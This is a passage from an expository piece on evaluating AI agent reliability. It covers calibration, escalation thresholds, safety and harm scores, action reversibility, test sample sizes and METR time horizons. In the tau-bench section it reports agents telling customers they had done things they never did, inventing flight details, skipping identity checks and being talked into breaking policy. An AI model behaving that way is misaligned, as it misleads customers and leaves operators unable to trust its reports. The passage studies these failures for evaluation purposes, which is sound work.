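Poor calibration is also much easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough past results, a tester can learn that this agent succeeds when it says "60%" and adjust the numbers to match. Adjusting them doesn't help if the agent gives the same number every time. A benchmark should therefore report calibration and discrimination separately, and a buyer who wants to automate part of a job should look at discrimination first.

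### Setting a threshold for acting alone

An operator can set a confidence threshold above which the agent acts and below which it escalates the case to a person. Raising the threshold leaves the agent with fewer cases but, if its confidence is informative, a higher success rate on them. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer.

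Suppose tests of the refund agent, scaled to 2,000 requests a day, gave the results below. The last column adds the mistakes the employee misses among escalated requests, assuming a 90% catch rate as before.

| Agent acts alone if confidence is | Requests handled alone | Success rate on them | Mistakes among them | Mistakes that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 2,000 (100%) | 98% | 40 | 40 |
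| At least 90% | 1,800 (90%) | 99% | 18 | 20 |
| At least 95% | 1,400 (70%) | 99.5% | 7 | 10 |
| At least 99% | 1,000 (50%) | 99.9% | 1 | 5 |
| Never | 0 | – | 0 | 4 |

With the 99% threshold, the employee reviews half as many requests as with full review, and only one more mistake a day gets through. If the agent's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, reviewing half of the requests would let 22 mistakes through. No threshold can meet a target of one bad refund a day, because the employee misses more than that even when reviewing every request.

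The best threshold depends on costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, start from an agent that is right with probability $p$. Acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, where $c_w$ is the cost of a mistake, and escalating costs $c_\ell$ in labour. The two are equal at

$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If a review costs the shop $1 and a mistake costs $50, the agent should act alone only if it is at least 98% likely to be right. If a mistake costs $1,000, the threshold is 99.9%. An agent that states its confidence in whole percentages can't report 99.9%, which is another reason to have the employee review every large refund. These thresholds hold only if the probabilities are well calibrated and the reviewer catches every mistake.

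Letting the model choose its own threshold for acting is risky. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each case, and asked whether to act or escalate. Two models tended to act once the accuracy passed about 55%, while four needed more than 90%. Model size didn't explain the difference. Telling one Qwen model that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation barely changed its decisions unless it reasoned at length first, and even then it chose correctly only 78.8% of the time. Having the agent state its confidence as a number and the scaffold apply the threshold is safer.

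A model can also be less accurate when it is more confident. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) compared models' accuracy on all questions with their accuracy on the 30% they were most confident about. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.7%, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3% to 55.1%. A confidence threshold would have kept DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and sent its better ones to a person. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy hardly changed with its confidence.

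Two agents with nearly the same success rate can therefore need different amounts of supervision. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. In one kind of audit, the agent had to decide whether a patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

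Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's review policy on one set of cases, froze it, and tested it on another. Testing on separate cases is essential because the threshold that looks best on one set of tasks partly reflects luck. A threshold can also be needlessly strict. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 cut the share of decisions the agent made alone from 69% to 44%. At the lower setting, only one of its 251 decisions was invalid, and the agent recovered from it.

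### Asking for confidence before the agent acts

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence only after each run, when they could see the whole conversation, and prompted them to consider any errors, missing steps and ambiguities. Other methods use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or train a separate program to predict failure. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because companies that sell access to leading models usually hide the internal data, and training a predictor requires labelled results for each model.

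A tester has to ask a refund agent for its confidence before the refund is sent, because afterwards the money has gone. The tester can ask at the start, or after the agent has done all its lookups and prepared the refund but before the scaffold sends anything. The second option gives the agent more information, though this doesn't always make its estimate more accurate.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether three models could predict their own success on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it could also see the proposed fix. Every model was overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of tasks, but predicted a success rate of 77% when reviewing the finished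 work.

The early estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the late ones for all three models, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The late estimates may be worse because a tidy-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one task, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the reviewer saw the code, which was wrong. Estimates made during the work were no better. On 97% of Claude's tasks, confidence fell as the run went on, but by similar amounts whether the run was succeeding or failing.

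Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Claude's confidence fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, so the prompt may also have made it better at telling the two apart, whereas GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell equally on both. A simple statistical correction of GPT-5.2-Codex's original estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, but didn't make them any better at identifying failures.

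Past results may help some agents judge their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident as they saw their own successes and failures, but many other models didn't.

Developers can also train agents to predict their own failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small Qwen model for stating a confidence at each step that matched the eventual result. On recorded runs from three simulated environments, the AUROC of its confidence scores rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In live runs, the agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. If that holds more widely, confidence scores will help most with agents that always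 fail the same kinds of request, and least with erratic agents, whose failures are already the hardest to plan for.

Hathidara also tested how well a formula could predict success from only the step number and the length of the output. It reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 and beat the trained model's confidence in two of the three environments. Long runs often fail, so an agent can appear to have insight when its confidence merely falls as the run gets longer. Every benchmark of confidence should include this check, because if counting steps predicts failure just as well, the operator can do that instead.

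### Calibration has improved more than discrimination

Among the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, calibration was noticeably better in newer models and generally best in Claude models. On GAIA's research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench's airline tasks, all the models were badly overconfident, and the only improvement was a modest one in the newer Claude models.

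Discrimination generally rose on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. The gains on the airline tasks were of limited use. When Rabanser and colleagues plotted success rates against the share of tasks an agent would keep at each threshold, most models did no better on the airline tasks than if they had escalated tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed some ability to pick out their failures. On GAIA, most models showed a modest ability to do so, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did particularly well.

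Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration may have improved because developers trained their models to be less overconfident. Rising accuracy could also explain part of the improvement. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of 0.45 when it succeeds half the time and 0.15 when it succeeds 80% of the time, although it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Higher accuracy doesn't automatically improve discrimination, which may be one reason discrimination has lagged.

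The airline results are also imprecise. An agent that succeeds in 80% of 130 runs has only 26 failures to compare with its successes, and these may come from as few as six tasks. Failures become rarer as agents improve, so a benchmark for strong agents needs many more tasks to measure discrimination than to measure the success rate.

### Compliance and harm severity

A constraint is a rule that the agent must follow whatever else it does, such as never changing a booking without the customer's consent. Rabanser and colleagues define compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, as the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no constraint. Harm severity applies only to the other tasks. Each gets the weight of its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The harm score, $S_{\text{harm}}$, is one minus the average of these weights, so a higher score means milder violations. The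 combined safety score subtracts the frequency of violations multiplied by their average weight:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

An agent with medium-severity violations in 2% of tasks scores $1 - 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99$, and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks also scores $1 - 0.01 \times 1 = 0.99$. Few shops would consider the two equivalent, since at 2,000 requests a day the first would commit 40 medium violations and the second 20 severe ones, such as deleting customer accounts.

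The weights make such cases more likely, because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. If a deleted account costs the shop a thousand times as much as a slightly wrong refund, the score doesn't reflect nearly all of that difference. The scale is also more lenient than its labels suggest. GPT-4o judged the runs and rated the severity of each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions placed exposure of personal data between 6 and 8, which counts only as medium, because the conversion to weights puts every rating above 5.5 and up to 8 in that category.

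The harm score can also get worse when an agent gets safer. Suppose an agent commits eight low-severity and two high-severity violations in 1,000 tasks, which gives a harm score of 0.6. If its developers eliminate the eight low-severity violations, the harm score falls to 0 because only the severe ones remain, while the combined score rises slightly, from 0.996 to 0.998. The harm score can therefore be misleading when read without the number of violations.

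Rabanser and colleagues had good reason to keep safety out of the overall reliability average. As a fourth equal part, it would lower the score of the agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks by only 0.0025 points. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead. This is sensible, but an unsafe agent can still top the reliability ranking, and the safety score is itself an average that obscures the rare severe cases.

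A benchmark can avoid both by publishing the number of violations at each level of severity and setting a limit for each. An agent that exceeds any limit would get no overall score. If the shop knows what mistakes cost, the benchmark should also report the expected loss in dollars, which requires no arbitrary weights. Very rare harms may not show up in the test at all, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the agent won't cause them.

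### Violations on τ-bench

For the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues had the judge check whether the agent charged or refunded the wrong amount, changed or cancelled something without the customer's request or consent, skipped an identity check, or let a customer talk it into breaking the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. However, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* warn that even infrequent severe violations can rule out deployment.

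Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wrong amounts to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions. If so, the shop can prevent many of these errors by having a program calculate each refund and leaving the agent to decide whether the customer is entitled to one. A wrong refund usually fails the ordinary database check too, so the success rate may already reflect part of the improvement in safety.

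Other violations leave the database correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for these in successful runs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Their judge, GPT-5, made four main comparisons:

- the agent's actions with the policy
- what it told the customer about the policy with the actual text
- what it said it had done with the tool calls in the log
- the facts it stated with the data its tools had returned

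It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of successful runs, depending on the model, failed at least one of these checks. When a success had to pass all of them, GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and its chance of succeeding four times out of four fell from 58% to 24%. The stricter rule also changed the ranking on retail tasks, where Mistral-Large-3 had led Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% but now trailed it by 16% to 27%.

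The judge seems to have been mostly right. Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the airline successes it had rejected and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the rejections for each model. They didn't check the successes it had accepted as thoroughly, so it may have missed some violations. Their rule gives a misquoted policy the same weight as an unauthorised refund, as they acknowledge, so the stricter success rate is a poor measure of harm.

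Each model had its own typical faults. GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something, got the customer's agreement and then never did it. Mistral-Large-3 invented flight details and got refund sums wrong. A company could guard against the first fault by comparing promises with tool calls, but to guard against the second it would need to check every figure in the agent's messages.

Weaker models can break rules in nearly every run. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled runs on a newer version of the benchmark and found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures aren't comparable with those of Cao and colleagues, who looked only at successful runs and used different checks.

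### Writing constraints that a grader can check

"Handle customer data responsibly" is a reasonable aim but a poor constraint, because two graders could disagree about almost any run. A usable constraint specifies the forbidden action, the exceptions and the evidence that would show a violation. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, count an unauthorised change only if the agent cancelled, deleted or modified something without the customer's request or confirmation. Refusing a customer's cancellation request isn't a violation if the policy forbids the cancellation.

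A measure of compliance should count every breach, whether or not it causes damage. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller volunteers a booking number. This does no harm if the caller is the real customer, but another caller could have guessed the number.

A designer can often change the environment so that a program can do the checking. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* gave its agents a tool for requesting permission, which stores the customer's answer as structured data instead of leaving it in the conversation. The shop could then forbid any refund unless the log contains the customer's consent to the same amount, recorded after the last change to that amount. A program can apply this rule to every run without error, provided the deployed agent has the same tool.

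Each rule also needs some tasks in which breaking it would be the quickest way to satisfy the customer, and each of these tasks should be paired with a legitimate version, as the refusal tasks are. If the customers in the tasks always confirm readily, for example, the benchmark will not detect an agent that skips confirmation when people are impatient.

Pan and colleagues argue that an agent behaves reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and escalates, and that testers should count this as a success. That is fair as long as the benchmark also reports how often the agent escalates, because otherwise an agent that hands over every request would have a perfect record.

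### Classifying actions by whether anyone can undo them

The harm a mistake does depends partly on whether someone can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples here are for the refund desk.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act alone |
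| Restorable | Editing an internal note that has a saved earlier version | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Issuing a voucher that the shop can cancel before use | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Sending a refund to the wrong person's card | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Emailing one customer's address to another | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if the system has fully recorded the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An undo command is not enough by itself. Even when all three conditions hold, restoring can do damage. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's mistake but also erased everything a colleague had written since the copy was saved.

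Raters can disagree about which class a tool belongs in. One of the two researchers, assisted by an AI, re-rated 148 tools and agreed with the original list on only 75. The suggested rules are also too strict for many jobs. They count any deliberate message to an outsider as irreversible, so a customer-service agent that followed the rules literally could never reply to a customer on its own. In 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, Waghmare and Sufi's default approval rule would have interrupted the agent 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request for approval.

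Reversibility is therefore more useful for setting how confident an agent must be before it acts than as the only rule for what it may do. The shop could let its agent issue a cancellable voucher at 90% confidence, require 99% for a refund to the original card, and have an employee handle any refund to a new card. The test should apply the same thresholds and record the agent's confidence just before each of these actions, because a single confidence figure for the whole run doesn't show whether the agent was sure of an irreversible step.

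## How many runs are needed, for rare failures and long tasks

The shop can stop reviewing refunds once its agent succeeds on at least 99.95% of requests. An agent that fails on one request in 2,000, the most this allows, would get through 500 test requests without a failure 78% of the time. An agent that fails three times as often would do so 47% of the time, so 500 requests without a failure hardly help the shop tell the two agents apart.

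### Clean runs and the rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability $f$ on each run and its runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. After a clean test, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would have made the result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

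Statisticians call this the rule of three. At $1.84 a run, the average cost in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study, it gives these figures:

| Success rate to show | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | $550 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | $5,510 |
| 99.95% | 5,990 | $11,020 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | $55,120 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | $551,200 |

The price depends heavily on the task. GPT-6.1 Sol's attempts at ShellBench cost 19 cents each, so the shop could run its 5,990 requests for about $1,140 at that rate. A run of *Agents' Last Exam* costs $3 to $10, so the same number of runs would cost $18,000 to $60,000.

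Each failure increases the number of runs needed. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 4,740 runs if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail. The tester should set the number of runs and the number of permitted failures beforehand, because a developer who starts again after each failed test will eventually get 299 clean runs in a row from an agent that isn't reliable enough.

Tests that permit no failures also often reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 200 runs fails half as often as a 99% standard allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A test that permits up to three failures in 773 runs sets the same standard, and this agent would pass it 46% of the time.

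If some runs fail, the tester should report an interval for the failure rate. The usual formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, is inaccurate for rates near 0% or 100%. For 5 failures in 500 runs, it gives 0.1% to 1.9%, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.3% to 2.3%. For no failures, the usual formula gives a margin of zero.

Even 500 test runs can leave a wide margin of error. The shop's weighted runs gave an estimate of 40 failures a day, plus or minus about 25. The shop can conclude that the agent isn't ready to work alone, but not whether the employee will have to catch 15 mistakes a day or 65.

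### Why repeats of a task count for less

Running 100 tasks 30 times each gives 3,000 runs, apparently enough to show 99.9%. But the second run of a task usually ends like the first, so it adds less information than a run of a new task. If two runs of the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, then $T$ tasks run $K$ times each are worth about as much, for estimating the average success rate, as this many independent runs:

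$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{TK}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth 194.

| Runs of each of 100 tasks | Total runs | Independent runs they are worth | Cost at $1.84 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | $184 |
| 5 | 500 | 167 | $920 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 194 | $5,520 |
| No limit | – | 200 | – |

Going from 5 runs per task to 30 costs six times as much and adds 27 runs' worth of information. A tester would learn far more by spending the $920 on 500 different tasks, run once each, if we ignore the cost of writing those tasks.

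The correlation depends on the agent. It is $(\text{pass}^2 - p^2)/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the success rate and pass^2 is the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. Among the three agents with an 80% success rate in the discussion of consistency, the correlation is 1 for the steady one, 0 for the erratic one and 0.375 for the mixed one.

Repeated runs of the same task can be highly correlated in real tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its tasks about six to eight times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, the correlation was about 0.67, and six runs of one task gave as much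 information as 1.4 runs of different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across METR's data, 83% of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the chance of success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, about 60% would have done so.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended clustered standard errors for data like this. With equal numbers of runs per task, the tester first averages the runs of each task, then calculates the standard error from those $T$ averages alone:

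$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\bar y_t - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $\bar y_t$ is the success rate on task $t$ and $\bar y$ is the average over all tasks. For an agent with an 80% success rate, treating the 3,000 runs as independent gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the clustered margin is 5.6 points. Miller found that clustered standard errors could be more than three times as large as ordinary ones on popular benchmarks.

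Different tasks can also form a cluster, such as refund requests made from one template. METR sorts its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks. It calculates margins of error by repeatedly drawing a random sample of families, then of tasks within them, then of runs, and redoing the whole analysis each time.

### When to add tasks and when to add runs

More tasks reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks as well as the uncertainty from luck within each task, while more runs of the same tasks reduce only the second. Tasks cost money to write, however. If a finished task costs $a$ and a run costs $b$, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to run each task about this many times:

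$$K = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.5. If a program generates tasks for $1 each and a run costs $1.84, the tester should run each task once. If a person writes and checks each task for $100 and a run still costs $1.84, the tester should run each task about seven times. If an expert's project costs $5,000 to prepare and $10 per run, the tester should run it about 22 times.

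This formula applies only to the average success rate. Measuring pass^k and checking whether a developer has fixed a particular failure both require repeated runs of the same task, whatever they cost.

A test with no failures needs separate treatment because it has no variation from which to calculate a correlation or a clustered error. If an agent passes 100 tasks 30 times each, the upper bound on its failure rate depends on how failures arise. If they occur at random, the bound is 0.1%. If the agent always fails certain kinds of request, the test has only 100 chances to include one, and the bound is 3%. The results should report both bounds. The shop has no reason to assume that failures are random, so it needs about 6,000 different requests, which it could draw from three days of its log.

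### The limits of testing

Demonstrating aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing can't establish such low failure rates.

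They also rejected a common workaround, which is to have several teams write the same program independently and use the output most versions agree on. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million runs. But engineers can't assume independence, and confirming it would take as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes such agents especially poor candidates for this approach. If two agents each fail once in 1,000 runs and share a tenth of those failures, both fail about once in 10,000 runs instead of once in a million.

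Agents do have an advantage over aircraft, since a tester can run thousands of copies in parallel. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes three million runs, or $5.5 million at $1.84 each, which a large company could afford. The test's accuracy is a tighter limit than money. Suppose one real request in 100,000 is of a kind missing from the test, and the agent always fails it. The agent's true failure rate is then at least ten times the bound, however many runs the test includes.

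Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone who begins with no view about a program's failure rate, and sees it run for some period without failing, should give it about a 50% chance of running for another period of the same length. For separate runs, if every failure rate is equally likely at the outset, the chance that $n$ clean runs will be followed by $m$ more is

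$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 5,990 test requests with no bad refunds, the shop has a 50% chance of making none in the next three days and a 0.8% chance of making none in a year. That is acceptable for the shop, which tolerates one bad refund a day, but not for a company whose agent could delete a live database.

### Partial remedies and their assumptions

A tester can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on the dangerous cases. Suppose the shop knew that its agent failed only on requests above $500, which are 1% of the total. It would need 59 clean runs of such requests to show that the agent fails on fewer than 5% of them, and therefore on fewer than 0.05% of all requests. Showing the same with random requests would take about a hundred times as many runs. The smaller number depends entirely on the assumption that the other 99% of requests are safe, which is false for this shop, since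 most of its agent's failures are on small refunds. The method suits failures that only certain cases can produce, such as an unauthorised payment above $500.

Engineers also use accelerated tests, which deliberately make failures more common. A manufacturer that tests a component at high temperature usually has a formula for converting the result to normal use. Pan and colleagues suggest altered requests, injected errors and planted traps as the equivalents for AI systems. Nobody has established a conversion formula for agents, so these tests can find weaknesses but can't estimate how often they will cause failures in normal use.

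A third approach estimates the rate of a rare failure from more common near-failures. Suppose a wrong refund goes out only if the agent miscalculates the amount (one run in 100), misses the error when it checks its work (one time in 20), and the payment system's limit doesn't block it (one time in 10). Multiplying these rates gives one wrong refund in 20,000 runs. Showing directly that the rate is this low would take about 60,000 runs without a wrong refund, but a tester can estimate each stage from a few hundred. To test the later stages without waiting for new miscalculations, the tester can save the state of the environment after a miscalculation and restart from there many times. Each stage has to be estimated using runs that got past the earlier ones, because the errors the agent misses may also be the ones the payment limit is less likely to block. The estimate also leaves out failures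 that happen in other ways, such as sending the correct amount to the wrong customer.

Prior evidence can also shorten a test. If the previous version of the agent handled 5,000 requests without a failure, and the new one is at least as good, about 1,000 further clean runs would support a claim of 99.95% reliability. But the new version may not be as good, because an update can break requests that used to work. Littlewood and Strigini's objection applies here too, since nearly all the confidence in the result of a short test comes from the assumptions. The shop could count the old results as fewer clean runs, such as 500 instead of 5,000, and publish the bound with and without them.

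### How errors compound

A refund takes four or five steps, but a coding or research task can take hundreds. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result, its chance of finishing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.99% of steps right.

The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and correct their mistakes. If the same agent corrects nine out of ten errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the agent finishes 90% of the tasks. Tests of long tasks therefore need to let agents recover, for example by giving them readable error messages and enough time to try again.

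However, the formula is too optimistic if steps become harder when they are part of a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with a chain of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did the same 100 chains eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to 48.

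Zhao repeated the experiment on new chains and on a second model, and found the same kind of drop each time. When Zhao separated the causes on Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, and little from the request for more answers. The second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps. These are small models doing artificial sums without tools, so the size of the effect may be different for leading agents. Even so, the results are a good reason not to estimate success on a long job by multiplying success rates from short ones.

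### METR's time horizon

Most long tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. It isn't the time the agent spends working, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To measure it, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. The predicted success rate on a task of length $t$ is

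$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them were that long.

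METR published results from a longer set of tasks on November 20, 2026, in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR also added a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's own use, and its staff found none of them good enough.

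METR's headline figures are 50% time horizons. If an agent's 50% horizon is one working week, it fails about half of week-long tasks. Succeeding on the other half shows impressive capability, but an employer who wants to leave the agent unsupervised needs the horizon at a success rate of 99% or higher.

### Testing the constant failure rate

If one simple rule connected success to length, a 99% horizon would follow from the 50% one. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed such a rule in 2025, as Zhao recounts. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, so it has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

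$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 80% horizon should then be $\log_2(1/0.8) = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. The first prediction can be checked against METR's figures. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes those for o3 and GPT-5, and a research note for METR by Barry gives those for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's rule | 80% horizon from METR | Actual ratio |
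|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | just over 1 h | about 0.1 |

All three agents fall short of the prediction, the newest by the most. Some of the shortfall comes from METR's curve, which has only two parameters and can't fit short and long tasks separately. A few failures on very easy tasks therefore flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The ratio was then roughly 0.23, closer to the predicted 0.32 but still below it.

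By 2026, Ord had concluded that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, and that the rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curve can't support that conclusion either. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but across the whole set its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. On METR's curve, any ratio of 1/4 or less could come from such a mixture, and all three ratios in the table are in that range.

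If the failure rate is constant within each task, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model, this means that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded. But the calculation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task, and the experiments with sums cast doubt on that. METR's data therefore don't settle whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they go on. It would help to record at fixed checkpoints whether the agent is still on track, provided the tester can run the same opening steps in both a short and a long version of the task.

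### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

The choice of rule makes a large difference at 99%. For GPT-5, Ord's rule gives a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, while METR's logistic curve, if extended that far, gives about 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could determine the result.

Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, close to the 299 that the rule of three gives. METR's earlier set had 228 tasks for all lengths together. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, every agent would appear to level off at 98% success and have a 99% horizon of zero. Measuring human times on long tasks would also be very expensive, since having one person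 complete each of 300 week-long tasks would take 12,000 hours.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons. If so, they will improve quickly, but their current level is unknown. Kwa warns that a 50% horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%.

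### Criticism of the horizons themselves

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal progress. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and let difficulty vary freely with the time a task takes humans instead of assuming a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, on all 12 measures. They warn that the relationship may bend again for tasks longer than the current ones, where a benchmark has the least data.

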